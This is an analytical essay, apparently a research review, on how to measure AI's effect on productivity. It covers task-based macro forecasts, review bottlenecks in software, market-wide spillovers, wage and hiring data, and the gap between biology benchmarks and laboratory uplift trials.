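The simplest method multiplies two numbers. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, uses it to forecast total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined:

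productivity gain = share of the economy's tasks that AI affects × average cost saving on those tasks

This is a version of Hulten's theorem, a standard result in growth accounting. If an economy spends $4.60 of every $100 on certain tasks, and those tasks become 14.4% cheaper, it can produce the same things for 66 cents less. Those are Acemoglu's figures for the United States over ten years, so he forecasts a total gain of 0.66%, or about 0.06% a year. He calculates the $4.60 and the 14.4% from four inputs.

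| Input | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI, as a share of GDP | 20% | GPT-4's ratings of 19,265 task descriptions, weighted by wages |
| Share of those that AI can profitably do within ten years | 23% | a study of computer vision |
| Saving in labour costs on those tasks | 27% | two studies of people working with AI |
| Labour's share of total costs | 53.5% | national accounts |

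Only the 27% comes from research on people using AI. It averages a 40% saving in Noy and Zhang's randomised trial of short writing tasks and a 14% gain in an early version of the mostly non-randomised customer-support study. Acemoglu left out the 55.8% that Peng and colleagues found, because few other jobs resemble a well-defined coding task for which Copilot had extensive training. Including it would raise the labour saving to 36% and the forecast to 0.89%.

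Better trials would therefore improve only one of the four inputs. The weakest input is probably the 23%, which Acemoglu took from computer vision and applied to every kind of AI, a step he admits is "not an innocuous" one. If the true figure were 46%, the forecast would double regardless of the trial results.

Acemoglu thinks that 0.66% is, if anything, too high. He notes that few firms had invested in AI, that reorganising work around it is slow and costly, and that the studies tested tasks that are easy for AI to learn because success is easy to recognise. Assuming a labour saving of only 7% on harder tasks lowers the forecast by about a quarter. The 7% is a judgement from when the available studies covered chatbots and code completion. Coding agents can now finish some software projects that would take a person days or weeks (METR, 2026), so 7% now looks too low for at least one occupation.

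Critics have mostly disputed the inputs that did not come from trials. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) keeps the framework but assumes that AI affects more occupations, and more strongly. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a blog post on a draft of Acemoglu's paper that forecast 0.71% over the decade, considers 0.71 percentage points a year plausible, ten times as much. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that the paper leaves out the most important channels, such as AI making research faster, which could double productivity growth. Acemoglu does assume that no such effects occur within ten years. A trial in which people do their existing tasks with and without AI can't test that assumption.

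### When one stage holds up the rest

Hulten's theorem is an approximation for small savings. When AI makes a task several times faster, the effect on total output depends on how well more of that task's output can substitute for other inputs, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. At zero, inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like car bodies and engines, while at high values one can easily replace another.

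Suppose a firm makes software from two inputs, code and human review, which have equal weight. AI multiplies the amount of code by A, and the amount of review stays the same. With an elasticity of substitution σ, the standard formula is

new output ÷ old output = (½ × A^ρ + ½)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

An elasticity of 0.25 gives ρ = −3. If AI triples the code, A^ρ is 1/27, or 0.037, and the ratio is (0.0185 + 0.5)^(−1/3) = 1.24, so output rises by 24%. If AI supplies unlimited code, A^ρ falls to zero and the ratio is 0.5^(−1/3) = 1.26, so output cannot rise by more than 26%. The table gives the increase in output for other elasticities.

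| Elasticity | Twice the code | Three times the code | Unlimited code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 21% | 24% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 39% | 65% | 700% |
| 1 | 41% | 73% | no limit |

Forecasters who apply Hulten's theorem to large savings usually assume an elasticity of 1. For this firm, they would predict a 73% gain in output when the actual gain was 24%. With a saving as small as Acemoglu's 14.4%, an elasticity of 1 gives a gain of 8% and the firm's actual elasticity gives 7%, so the choice hardly matters.

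The calculation holds review fixed, which makes the bottleneck look tighter than it would be in a firm that can reorganise. Suppose staff had split their time equally between writing and reviewing code, and anyone can do either. After AI triples the speed of writing, the firm gets the most output by moving about 40% of the writing time to review. Output then rises by 55% instead of 24%. However fast writing became, output could rise by at most 152%, compared with 26% if review stayed fixed. Real programmers can't always review code they don't know, so the gains at most firms would probably fall between those with fixed review and those with free reallocation.

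### From code to released software

Demirer and colleagues estimated the elasticity of 0.25 from the GitHub data in which newer AI tools had larger effects. They followed each tool's effect through the stages of production, from lines of code and commits to pull requests (sets of changes that programmers submit for review) and finally releases.

Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with a programmer who had made a pull request on the same date a year earlier, because controls from the same year might have used AI without leaving a public trace. The effects below are for weeks 21 to 30 after adoption.

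| Outcome | Code completion | Agents working alongside | Agents working unattended | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | about +1,630% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | about +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | about +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | about +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured | about +30% |

AI-written code is often wordy, so lines of code may overstate the work done. Wordiness can't explain why the effect keeps shrinking from commits to releases. Measured by the same method, tools without AI had little lasting effect. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, and Docker, a tool for packaging software, raised them by 23%.

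The last column needs some care because it adds up effects on different people. The code-completion figures are for people who subscribed in 2022, and the rest are for people who adopted agents in 2025. The 180% increase in commits also includes unattended agents, which can't publish releases, while the 30% increase in releases excludes them. Without those agents, commits rise by about 145% and releases by 30%, which is still a large gap.

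The release figures are the least certain. They cover only programmers who had published something in the 11 weeks before adoption, a minority of the sample. Demirer and colleagues examined three agents separately, and only Claude Code had a clear effect on releases, at 29%. The estimates for the other two were close to zero. All the data come from public projects, so they don't show what happens inside companies.

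Demirer and colleagues also looked at whether anyone used the extra software. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before mid-2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months did not rise, and downloads of new Android apps and Chrome extensions were flat or falling. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%.

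Either the extra apps were worse or people had no more time and attention to give them. The data don't show which, and only the first would be a problem with production. People also need time to discover new apps, and the agents had been available for barely a year. Ratings are a crude measure of value, because an app that saves a small business an hour a day might never get ten ratings.

### Waiting for review

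Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared firms that adopted AI early with those that adopted it later or not at all. Their data cover about 300 million work events at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026, and come from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams.

After firms adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. These increases are much smaller than those on GitHub, partly because they average over everyone in the firm, including people who never used the agents. Chen and Stratton measured output by counting completed items in the firms' project-tracking systems, from single issues to whole features. They found small increases that could easily be due to chance, and for agents they could rule out a rise of more than 12%. The items did not become longer, judging by a model's predictions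 of how much time each would take.

Review appears to have held output back. Reviews took longer, reviewers wrote more comments, and they sent back a larger share of the changes for revision. This is more direct evidence of a bottleneck than the GitHub study provides, because it shows what went wrong during review. The extra code may still have been useful, because the data can't rule out a 12% rise in output, which would be about half the rise in pull requests.

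Neither study randomised anything. Chen and Stratton must assume that early and late adopters would otherwise have followed similar paths. They argue this is plausible because security checks, legal approval and pilots delay some firms much longer than others, for reasons unrelated to growth. But a firm that expects a busy year might hurry its approvals. Firms that pay to have their engineers' work tracked may also be unusual. Both studies found a smaller effect on finished software than on earlier stages of the work, despite using different data and comparison groups, so that pattern is more believable than either study's figures.

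### Old tasks, new tasks and value

Output can also rise by less than speed because people change what they do. When AI makes some tasks cheap, they do more of them, including some that were not worth doing before. METR therefore separates three measures:

- Uplift on old tasks is how many times longer the work people did before AI would take without it than with it.
- Uplift on new tasks is the same ratio for the work people choose to do once they have AI.
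- Uplift in value is how much more valuable their work becomes, after they have rearranged their time.

METR gives the example of an engineer with an eight-hour day. Without AI, a document and a pull request each take an hour, and the engineer does four of each. AI halves the time for a pull request, so the engineer now does four documents and eight pull requests.

The old day's work would take six hours with AI, so the uplift on old tasks is 8/6, or 33%. The new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, so the uplift on new tasks is 12/8, or 50%. If the value of a day is the square root of documents times pull requests, it rises 41%, from √16 to √32.

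Value lies between the other two for a reason economists know from measuring the cost of living. Comparing the two years' prices using last year's shopping basket ignores people's switch to whatever has become cheaper, while using this year's basket includes things they would never have bought at last year's prices. Similarly, the engineer could have used AI to do the old mix of work 1.33 times over but chose another mix, so the new day's work must be worth at least 1.33 times the old. Without AI, the engineer could have done two-thirds of the new mix in eight hours but preferred the old one, so the new day's work can't be worth more than 1.5 times the old.

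Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) prove this in *Formal Uplift* for anyone who chooses tasks to maximise value, if doubling the amount of every task doubles the total value. The proof also assumes that people know how much AI helps with each task. The programmers in METR's first trial did not know this, and someone who mistakenly moves towards tasks that AI slows down could end up outside the range.

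The range widens as AI's effect grows. If a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, the uplift is 67% on old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on new tasks. METR calls tasks that people do only because AI has made them quick "Cadillac tasks". Cunningham and Whitfill write that one of them began building personal apps when Claude could produce a working one from a single request. Each app would once have taken months, but he had built almost none before, which suggests that they were never worth much to him.

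The same problem affects forecasts of the whole economy. In 2025, Tamkin and McCrory estimated that the Claude chatbot raises productivity by around 17%, over 25 times Acemoglu's forecast, which used a version of the same rule. They estimated that people regularly use Claude for 11% of tasks, weighted by wages, and that it cuts the time for each by 80%. The 80% comes from requests that people chose to make. A category such as preparing reports and memos also includes memos that nobody would give to Claude, and people may now write more of the kind it does quickly. METR therefore thinks the 17% is probably too high.

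### What workers report and what their transcripts show

This distinction helps in interpreting the METR survey mentioned earlier, which covered 349 technical workers from February to April 2026. The median respondent said that AI made their work three times as fast, while the median answers to three differently worded questions about value were between 1.4 and 2 times. We would expect the speed figure to be higher if people answered that question by thinking of the tasks they do now.

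Respondents would also report a larger gain in speed than in value if they exaggerated both but exaggerated speed more. About 2% of those invited by email replied, and METR found many of the other respondents through its own contacts, so keen AI users could easily be over-represented. Two of the questions about value should have produced roughly the same answer but did not. The survey is better evidence that the gains in speed and value differ than of how large either gain is.

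METR also tried to measure time savings without self-reports, using 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions collected from seven of its technical staff in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the successful work in each session, and METR compared that with the time the staff had spent. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of about 1.5 for one person to 13 for another.

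METR calls these figures soft upper bounds. They measure uplift on new tasks, and only on the ones people gave to Claude Code. In a sample of eight pull requests from one staff member, about 47% of the estimated time was for work they would not have done without AI. The model's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of the staff's, and usually higher.

Even an accurate figure for how much AI speeds up a task would not apply to the whole working day. Suppose that a researcher spends four hours coding with AI, at four times the usual speed, and four hours in meetings. Without AI, that day's work would take 20 hours, so the uplift on the new mix of tasks is 2.5 times. If the researcher's days were also half coding and half meetings before AI, the old day's work would now take five hours, so the uplift on the old mix is 1.6 times. The increase in the value of the researcher's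 output lies somewhere between these two figures.

Programmers in METR's trials chose their tasks before they knew whether they could use AI. The tasks were therefore probably a mixture of old and new, so the result doesn't exactly match either measure.

### Bottlenecks can move

AI may also take over the later stages. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas accepts that code review and meetings hold back the gains from faster coding, but expects reorganisation, training and better tools to deliver those gains fairly soon.

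The GitHub data contain some evidence for this. Demirer and colleagues fitted their model to code completion, which helps only with writing code. In the fitted model, each stage depends more on the previous stage's output than in the equal-weight example, but the gain passes through five stages before it reaches a release. Even unlimited code would therefore raise releases by only about 9% in this model. Agents that work alongside the programmer raised releases by 20%, so if the model is roughly right, they must also have helped with later stages. Unattended agents raised pull requests by more than twice as much as commits, which is consistent with the agents preparing pull requests themselves.

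Code review is changing as well. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 programmers at a software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that AI should double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company almost reached the target in April 2026. Each reviewer's load doubled, automated tools soon reviewed more of the changes than people did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The rate at which the company had to undo changes stayed flat.

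So the company got past its bottleneck, judging by its own measure, merged pull requests. But these are an intermediate product, and the engineers knew managers were counting them. The company also gave staff unlimited AI tools and had many newer projects, where the gains were larger, so He and colleagues regard its results as an upper bound. Faults that a hurried reviewer misses can also take more than a few months to appear.

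Small improvements at a bottleneck can have large effects. When the invented firm wrote three times the code, with an elasticity of 0.25 and no staff changing tasks, its output was 24% higher than without AI. If AI also made review 50% more productive, the total gain would be 82%, and if it tripled review productivity too, output would triple. A trial that measured only code-writing would find the same threefold speed-up in all three cases. Someone who saw 180% more commits bring 30% more releases, and so divided every later coding gain by six, would be assuming that review never improves.

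## What changes when everyone has the tool?

A firm that removes its own bottlenecks may still gain less than a trial suggests, because its competitors have the same tool. Most trials give AI to a few hundred people in a much larger market, too few to have much effect on prices, wages or employers' habits. The trial therefore measures what someone gains from AI while everyone else works as before. When most people use the tool, prices, competition and other people's behaviour can all change. Economists call these changes general equilibrium effects.

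A trial can overstate the benefit of an AI tool if the people who have it compete with the control group. Suppose that 200 people in a town are looking for work, and half of them would normally find it within six months. Researchers give 100 of them an AI tool that helps with applications. Of those with the tool, 58% find work, compared with 44% of those without it, who lose some jobs to the tool's users. The measured effect is 14 percentage points. But 102 of the 200 people find work instead of 100, so the overall rate rises by only 1 percentage point.

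The table compares this with two other cases in which the tool's users do equally well.

| Effect on people without the tool | With the tool | Without it | Trial reports | Gain for the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They lose jobs to users | 58% | 44% | 14 points | 1 point |
| None | 58% | 50% | 8 points | 4 points |
| They benefit too | 58% | 54% | 4 points | 6 points |

The trial's estimate is largest in the row where the group gains least. Researchers who study only this town can't tell which row they are in, because they never see how many people would have found work if nobody had the tool. They also can't predict what would happen if all 200 had it. The benefit would disappear if the tool only moves its users ahead of other applicants, but some would remain if it also helps employers fill jobs that would have stayed empty.

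To separate these cases, researchers need some places where nobody gets the treatment. Two large experiments, in France and Kenya, included them.

### Competing for jobs in France

In 2007, the French Ministry of Labour began paying private agencies to help young graduates who had gone at least six months without steady work. In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012) sorted 235 local job markets into groups of five similar areas. Within each group, they randomly assigned each area a different share of eligible job seekers to be offered help: 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. They also randomly chose who in each area would get the offer.

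The main analysis covers 11,806 people who did not already have a job. After eight months, those offered help were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a long-term job than others in the same areas. In an ordinary trial, that figure would have been the estimated benefit. But people in those areas who got no offer were 2.1 points less likely to have a long-term job than people in areas where nobody got an offer. Compared with having no programme, the offer therefore improved a person's chances by only about 0.4 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

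Most job seekers who were offered help did not take it up, and they faced the same extra competition as those who were never offered it. Crépon and colleagues estimate that, for every 1,000 people who took part, 36 found long-term jobs because of the programme. Among the roughly 2,300 other eligible job seekers in the same areas, 48 missed out on jobs as a result. The researchers warn against taking the net loss of 12 jobs literally, since the data are also compatible with no change. If they had ignored the effect on others, they would have credited the programme with 57 jobs. After a year, those offered help no longer had an advantage.

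The harm to others was greatest in the most competitive job markets, where it reached 7.7 points, according to J-PAL's *Counseling and Job Placement for Young Graduate Job Seekers in France*. This fits the explanation that, when there are few vacancies, better applications change who gets hired more than how many people get hired.

The evidence has some weaknesses. The overall estimate of 2.1 points is only marginally significant, and the harm did not clearly increase with the share of people offered help. The harm appeared among men but not women, which the researchers had not expected and could not fully explain. Eligible graduates made up only about 19% of young job seekers on average, so even offering help to all of them changed the competition for jobs only slightly. The programme may also have reduced employment among ineligible people, but there were no data on them.

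### Spending in Kenya

People who don't get a treatment can also benefit from it. *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2022) studied a charity, GiveDirectly, that gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 poor households in rural Kenya. The experiment covered 653 villages, divided into groups, and the researchers randomly chose whether two-thirds or one-third of the villages in each group would get the money. In the villages that got it, every household with a thatched roof qualified, which was about a third of all households.

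In the peak year, the money amounted to more than 15% of the local economy. About 18 months after the payments began, recipients were spending 13% more than they would have without the programme, and so were households that received nothing. Recipients spent most of their money at local businesses, which then paid more in wages, so non-recipients earned more. Each dollar given out raised local economic activity by about $2.50.

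Prices rose by only 0.1% on average, so the extra spending bought more goods. Egger and colleagues tentatively suggest that many local businesses had time to spare. A typical shop or mill had one worker and fewer than two customers an hour, so it could sell more without hiring anyone.

A simple comparison of poor households in villages with and without the money shows a gain in yearly spending of $294, adjusted for local prices. Allowing for money spreading between villages raises the estimate to $339. Leaving out non-recipients would have been a larger omission, because they outnumbered recipients and gained $335 per household. However, the money came from donors outside the area. A tax-funded national programme would reduce some households' spending to increase that of others, so the total gain might be much smaller.

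The spillovers had opposite signs because the untreated people had different relationships with the treated. In France they competed for the same jobs, while in Kenya they sold things to people who now had more money to spend. AI can have both effects. A designer who works faster with AI may take clients from other designers, but cheaper designs help the shops that buy them. A trial that randomises designers would count the lost clients as part of the tool's benefit and leave out the benefit to shops.

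### When anyone can write a good application

Job applications are more like the French case. Employers can learn something about applicants from a carefully tailored application because it takes effort, and able workers have more reason to make that effort. Economists call such an application a signal. If AI can tailor an application in seconds, employers can no longer use a good one to identify the people who would do the job well.

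*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers send a short proposal and an asking price. Before language models were common, a proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored to the job improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as asking for $26 less, on jobs where bids ranged from $30 to $250. After the models spread, employers gave tailoring much less weight, and tailoring no longer predicted whether a worker would complete the job.

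Galdin and Silbert then used data from before the change to simulate a market in which written proposals carry no information. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5%, partly because workers who could not show their ability had to compete on price. The simulation models only the loss of information from proposals, so it leaves out any benefit from workers using AI to do the job.

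*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied a real tool on the same site and found a smaller disruption. In April 2023, Freelancer.com gave members on its more expensive plans a button that writes a tailored cover letter. The study compared workers with and without access, using more than 5 million applications. Access raised a worker's chance of hearing back from an employer by 5.2%, although the researchers say this estimate is not robust. Across the market, the correlation between tailoring and hearing back fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, since employers could not tell which were which, so people who still wrote their own letters got less credit for the effort.

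Cui, Dias and Ye found no change in the total number of interviews or hires, or in wages. The workers were competing for the same jobs, so a forecaster who multiplied the 5.2% by the number of workers would have wrongly predicted thousands of extra replies from employers. Employers relied more on workers' past ratings, which protects the quality of hiring but makes it harder for newcomers to get started. The data end five months after the launch, so they don't show whether employers later found better ways to judge applicants, such as short paid tests.

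### Pay and hiring in Denmark

Widespread use can also mean that workers produce more but earn less. Suppose a freelance writer sells ten articles a week for $100 each, and AI halves the time each one takes. If no other writer had AI, the writer could sell 20 articles and earn $2,000. If every writer had it, competition would push the price down. At $60 an article, clients might buy 20% more, so the writer would sell 12 articles and earn $720 while working 40% fewer hours. A trial would correctly show that AI halves the time per article, but the writer's weekly income could double or fall by 28%.

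The most detailed evidence on pay comes from Denmark. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations where chatbots are especially useful, including software development, teaching and journalism. It linked their answers to official records of pay and hours, then compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT's release. It found no effect on pay or hours and could rule out average effects above 2%. Even people who used chatbots every day or reported large productivity gains saw no difference in pay.

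These results are consistent with the trials that found large effects on particular tasks. An earlier version of Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) estimated that users saved only 3% of their time on average, so pay would have risen by about 3% even if workers had received the whole benefit. In the later version, 85% of users said they spent the saved time on other work. The one clear change was that users were more likely to have moved to a new occupation. Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for those who moved than for other workers, but too few moved to raise the average.

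Comparing users with non-users can't detect an effect that both groups share. If AI had cut pay by 5% for everyone in an occupation, the study would still have found a difference of zero. The same limitation applies to its findings on young workers. Their employment fell in the exposed occupations, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than elsewhere. Humlum and Vestergaard conclude that the firms adopting AI did not drive the decline. This is good evidence against the simplest explanation, that firms replaced their own junior staff with chatbots, but weaker evidence against an indirect effect, in which firms without AI lose business to firms with it and stop hiring.

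The latest version of the study appeared in March 2026, but its records end in December 2024, before coding agents were in wide use. Newer Danish records show a larger change. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) followed firms that first reported using AI in 2023. By late 2025, these firms' employment had fallen about 11% below its earlier trend, relative to firms that did not use AI. The whole gap came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff, which hired fewer people but did not lay off more. Wages did not change.

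Bonin and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap, since a firm might adopt AI and slow its hiring as parts of the same plan. The contrast with the earlier study probably has causes besides the later data, because the gap was already about 6% two years after adoption. The studies also define adoption differently, as one asked workers what their employers encouraged and the other asked firms whether they used AI. Employment across the economy has hardly changed so far, partly because the shrinking firms employ few people. Forecasters who applied the 11% to all of Denmark would also have to assume that the workers those firms didn't hire found no jobs elsewhere.

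### Attackers and defenders

Trials of dangerous capabilities usually measure what AI does for an attacker while the target stays the same. In a hacking trial, for example, researchers set up a computer system with known flaws and measure how many people break in with and without AI. Outside the trial, the people who run such systems can also use AI to find and fix flaws first. The attackers' uplift alone is therefore not enough to estimate the change in harm.

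A simple model shows how much the defenders' response matters:

flaws exploited = number of flaws × daily chance that attackers exploit each one × days before it is fixed

Suppose that a company's software has 1,000 flaws and that AI doubles the daily chance of an attack on each.

| Situation | Daily chance | Days before a fix | Flaws exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has AI | 0.05% | 40 | 20 |
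| Only attackers have AI | 0.1% | 40 | 40 |
| AI also speeds up fixes | 0.1% | 10 | 10 |
| Reports of new flaws overwhelm the repair staff | 0.1% | 60 | 60 |

A trial would find the same doubling in the last three rows, although the number of exploited flaws doubles, halves or triples.

It is hard to tell from counts of recorded flaws which of these situations is closest to reality. If recorded software flaws rose from 20,000 one year to 40,000 the next because AI helped people find them, and attackers exploited 1% of them in both years, the number exploited would rise from 200 to 400.

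The steady share would suggest that attackers had not used AI to exploit a larger proportion of discovered flaws. But the number of exploited flaws would have doubled, from 200 to 400. Finding more flaws can still help defenders, because many of them already existed and attackers might otherwise have found them first.

That benefit depends on someone fixing the flaws. If AI finds them faster than people can repair them, the result could look like the bottom row of the table.

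Such counts also leave out much of what determines harm. One exploited flaw may affect a dozen computers or millions. Attackers may keep the flaws they find secret, so nobody records them. If most of the newly recorded flaws are minor, the overall share exploited could stay the same even while attackers exploit a growing proportion of the serious ones. Nobody can observe how many attacks there would have been without AI, so even accurate counts would not show whether attackers or defenders had gained more.

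### Slower defences in biology

Defenders may have a harder time keeping up in biology than in software. A company can send a finished software fix to millions of computers within a day. The first Covid-19 vaccines reached the public about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, although researchers had designed one of them within days. Most of the delay came from testing and manufacturing, so AI that only speeds up design would save little time. A fast-spreading disease could do most of its damage before a vaccine arrived.

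There are also reasons to expect a smaller gap. Attackers also have to do slow physical work, and AI did not measurably help novices complete it in the trial by Hong and colleagues. Better ventilation, stocks of masks, and checks on who is ordering synthetic DNA can be in place before an attack and work against many diseases. Software defence is also slower than the comparison implies, because hospitals and factories often run old machines that nobody updates.

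These points weaken the contrast between biology and hacking but don't remove it. Prepared defences help only if governments and companies pay for them in advance, which AI alone does not make them do. Software defenders also learn from constant small attacks, whereas a single biological attack could kill a great many people before anyone could learn from it. A government would therefore take a bigger risk by assuming that defenders' gains from AI would cancel out a measured uplift in biology than by assuming the same for hacking.

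## What have the biology trials found, and why do they disagree with benchmarks?

So far, trials have found little clear benefit from AI in biology laboratory work, although AI models outscore experts on many biology benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks used to score models. Someone who read only the benchmark results would expect much more danger than someone who read only the laboratory trials.

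### Planning on paper

The first studies, in early 2024, tested planning. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an experiment on 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. A random half of each group could use GPT-4 and the internet, and the rest had only the internet. Participants typically took about three hours to write answers to five research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Specialists then scored the answers out of ten without knowing who had used AI.

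With AI, accuracy was 0.88 points higher among the experts and 0.25 higher among the students, but neither difference was statistically significant. Only the experts had a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, so their larger gain doesn't show that AI helps experts more.

In the RAND report *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) tested teams instead of individuals and gave them much longer. They found that the models of the time made no measurable difference to the risk, but they had only 15 teams of three. Walsh (2024) warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that both studies had such serious limitations that policymakers should treat them as a guide to further research, not as definitive findings. Neither study tested whether anyone could carry out a plan in a laboratory.

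### Scores above the experts

Benchmark scores rose quickly after that. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *LABBench2* (2026) reports that models had also passed human level on an older set of hard questions about planning work with DNA. METR points out that while models scored below experts, companies could use those scores to help rule out a serious risk. Once models did better than experts on most of the tests, companies needed to know what the scores meant for the people using the models.

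Zhang and colleagues tested this on computers, with no laboratory work. They gave novices eight sets of difficult biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI got over 17% of answers right, compared with about 5% for those with only the internet, so their accuracy was about 3.4 times as high. The paper describes them as 4.16 times more accurate because it uses a ratio of odds.

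Novices with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four tests that experts had taken. On the virology test, for example, the novices scored 28% and the experts 22%. Only ten people, all from non-scientific backgrounds, took the written tests, alternating between working with and without AI, and another 47 mostly did one programming task each. The difference is still too large to dismiss as chance, and it suggests that a model's benchmark ability can help beginners, at least with answering benchmark questions.

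### The Active Site trial

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues used the same generation of models and found a much smaller effect. Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran it from June to August 2025. The 153 participants had at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. They had 39 four-hour sessions, 156 hours in total.

Half of the participants could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet. These versions had no safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before random assignment, so the trial measured the effect of access to the models rather than of training.

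Participants worked alone, with no instructions beyond safety training and a goal for each task. They had to find a method, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and learn to use the equipment. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a relatively harmless virus. The trial also included a warm-up task in handling small amounts of liquid and a measurement task. Active Site's summary of the trial, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, gives the success rates.

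| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling liquids | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The bottom row shows the main outcome, which the researchers chose in advance. The result surprised most of the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues, who typically expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group to complete all three. Virologists were furthest off, with median forecasts of 40% and 30%.

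### One trial, two descriptions

Hong and colleagues report both "no significant difference" and "a modest performance benefit". The two descriptions are compatible because they are based on different parts of the data.

Only four people with AI and five without it completed all three core tasks. With so few successes, the trial could not reliably detect even a doubling of the success rate, so the lack of a significant difference does not show that AI had no effect.

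Far more people completed single tasks, so those results are more informative. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among people who attended nearly every session, the success rates were 80% and 63%, a statistically significant difference by the researchers' test.

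That last result is weaker than it looks. The researchers tested only for a benefit, and a test for a difference in either direction would have put the result right at the usual threshold for statistical significance. They also tested four tasks separately, so if AI had no effect on any of them, the chance of at least one false positive would have been almost one in five. Leaving out people who attended less often also weakens the comparison between the randomized groups.

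Hong and colleagues analyzed all the data together by fitting a hierarchical model like the one Meager used for microcredit, with tasks in place of countries. They estimate that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Under the model, the probability that the effect is positive is about 86%. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less confidence than a test planned in advance.

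The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 out of 22 independent comparisons would be, because someone who gives up early also fails to complete every later step. It still suggests that AI helped people get started and get further. Whether that matters for risk depends on how much time people have.

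Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

### Plans that could not have worked

Many readers took the result as evidence that the need for tacit knowledge protects against misuse. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. If beginners fail because they lack it, improving written advice won't help them much.

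The DNA task seemed to support this view. Participants first had to choose materials and a method, which they could do entirely on a computer, and then do the work by hand. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, the original analysis counted 56 as having chosen correctly, but only 12 of those 56 completed the task. The other 44 appeared to have failed at the hands-on stage.

In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint project of RAND and the biosecurity research organisation SecureBio, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) checked this against the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the AI. They found that many people had requested several options, only some of them right, and had then used the wrong ones. They therefore recounted by what each person used in their last attempt.

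| What happened to the 77 people with AI | Original count | Recount |
|---|---|---|
| Requested no materials | 17 | 17 |
| Chose wrong materials or a wrong method | 4 | 31 |
| Had a workable plan but did not complete the task | 44 | 17 |
| Completed the task | 12 | 12 |

Of the 56 people, 29 could have succeeded at the hands-on stage, and 12 did. Counting only those 29 raises the success rate at that stage from 21% to as much as 41%. The rate for beginners in general is probably lower, because people who planned correctly may also have been better at the practical work.

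Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models often gave wrong advice, and did much worse when the user's prompt was poor. They also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered most. Some wrong choices may instead come from users ignoring good advice.

Better advice might have doubled the AI group's success rate on this task, by a rough and generous estimate. If all 60 people who requested materials had started with a workable plan, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 of the group's 77 members (32%) would have completed the task, compared with 18% of the internet group. Completing all three core tasks would still have been rare, because only 18% of the AI group produced the virus.

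The recount figures cover only the AI group. People with only the internet faced the same choices, and some must also have chosen badly. The figures therefore help explain why AI users failed, but they don't show whether the AI's advice was better or worse than what people could find by searching.

### How much of the barrier was physical?

The recount weakens the argument from tacit knowledge but does not refute it. Of the 65 people with AI who failed the DNA task, 17 are known to have had a workable plan. More than half of the 29 people with such a plan did not finish, so a lack of practical skill or some other problem in the laboratory stopped many of them.

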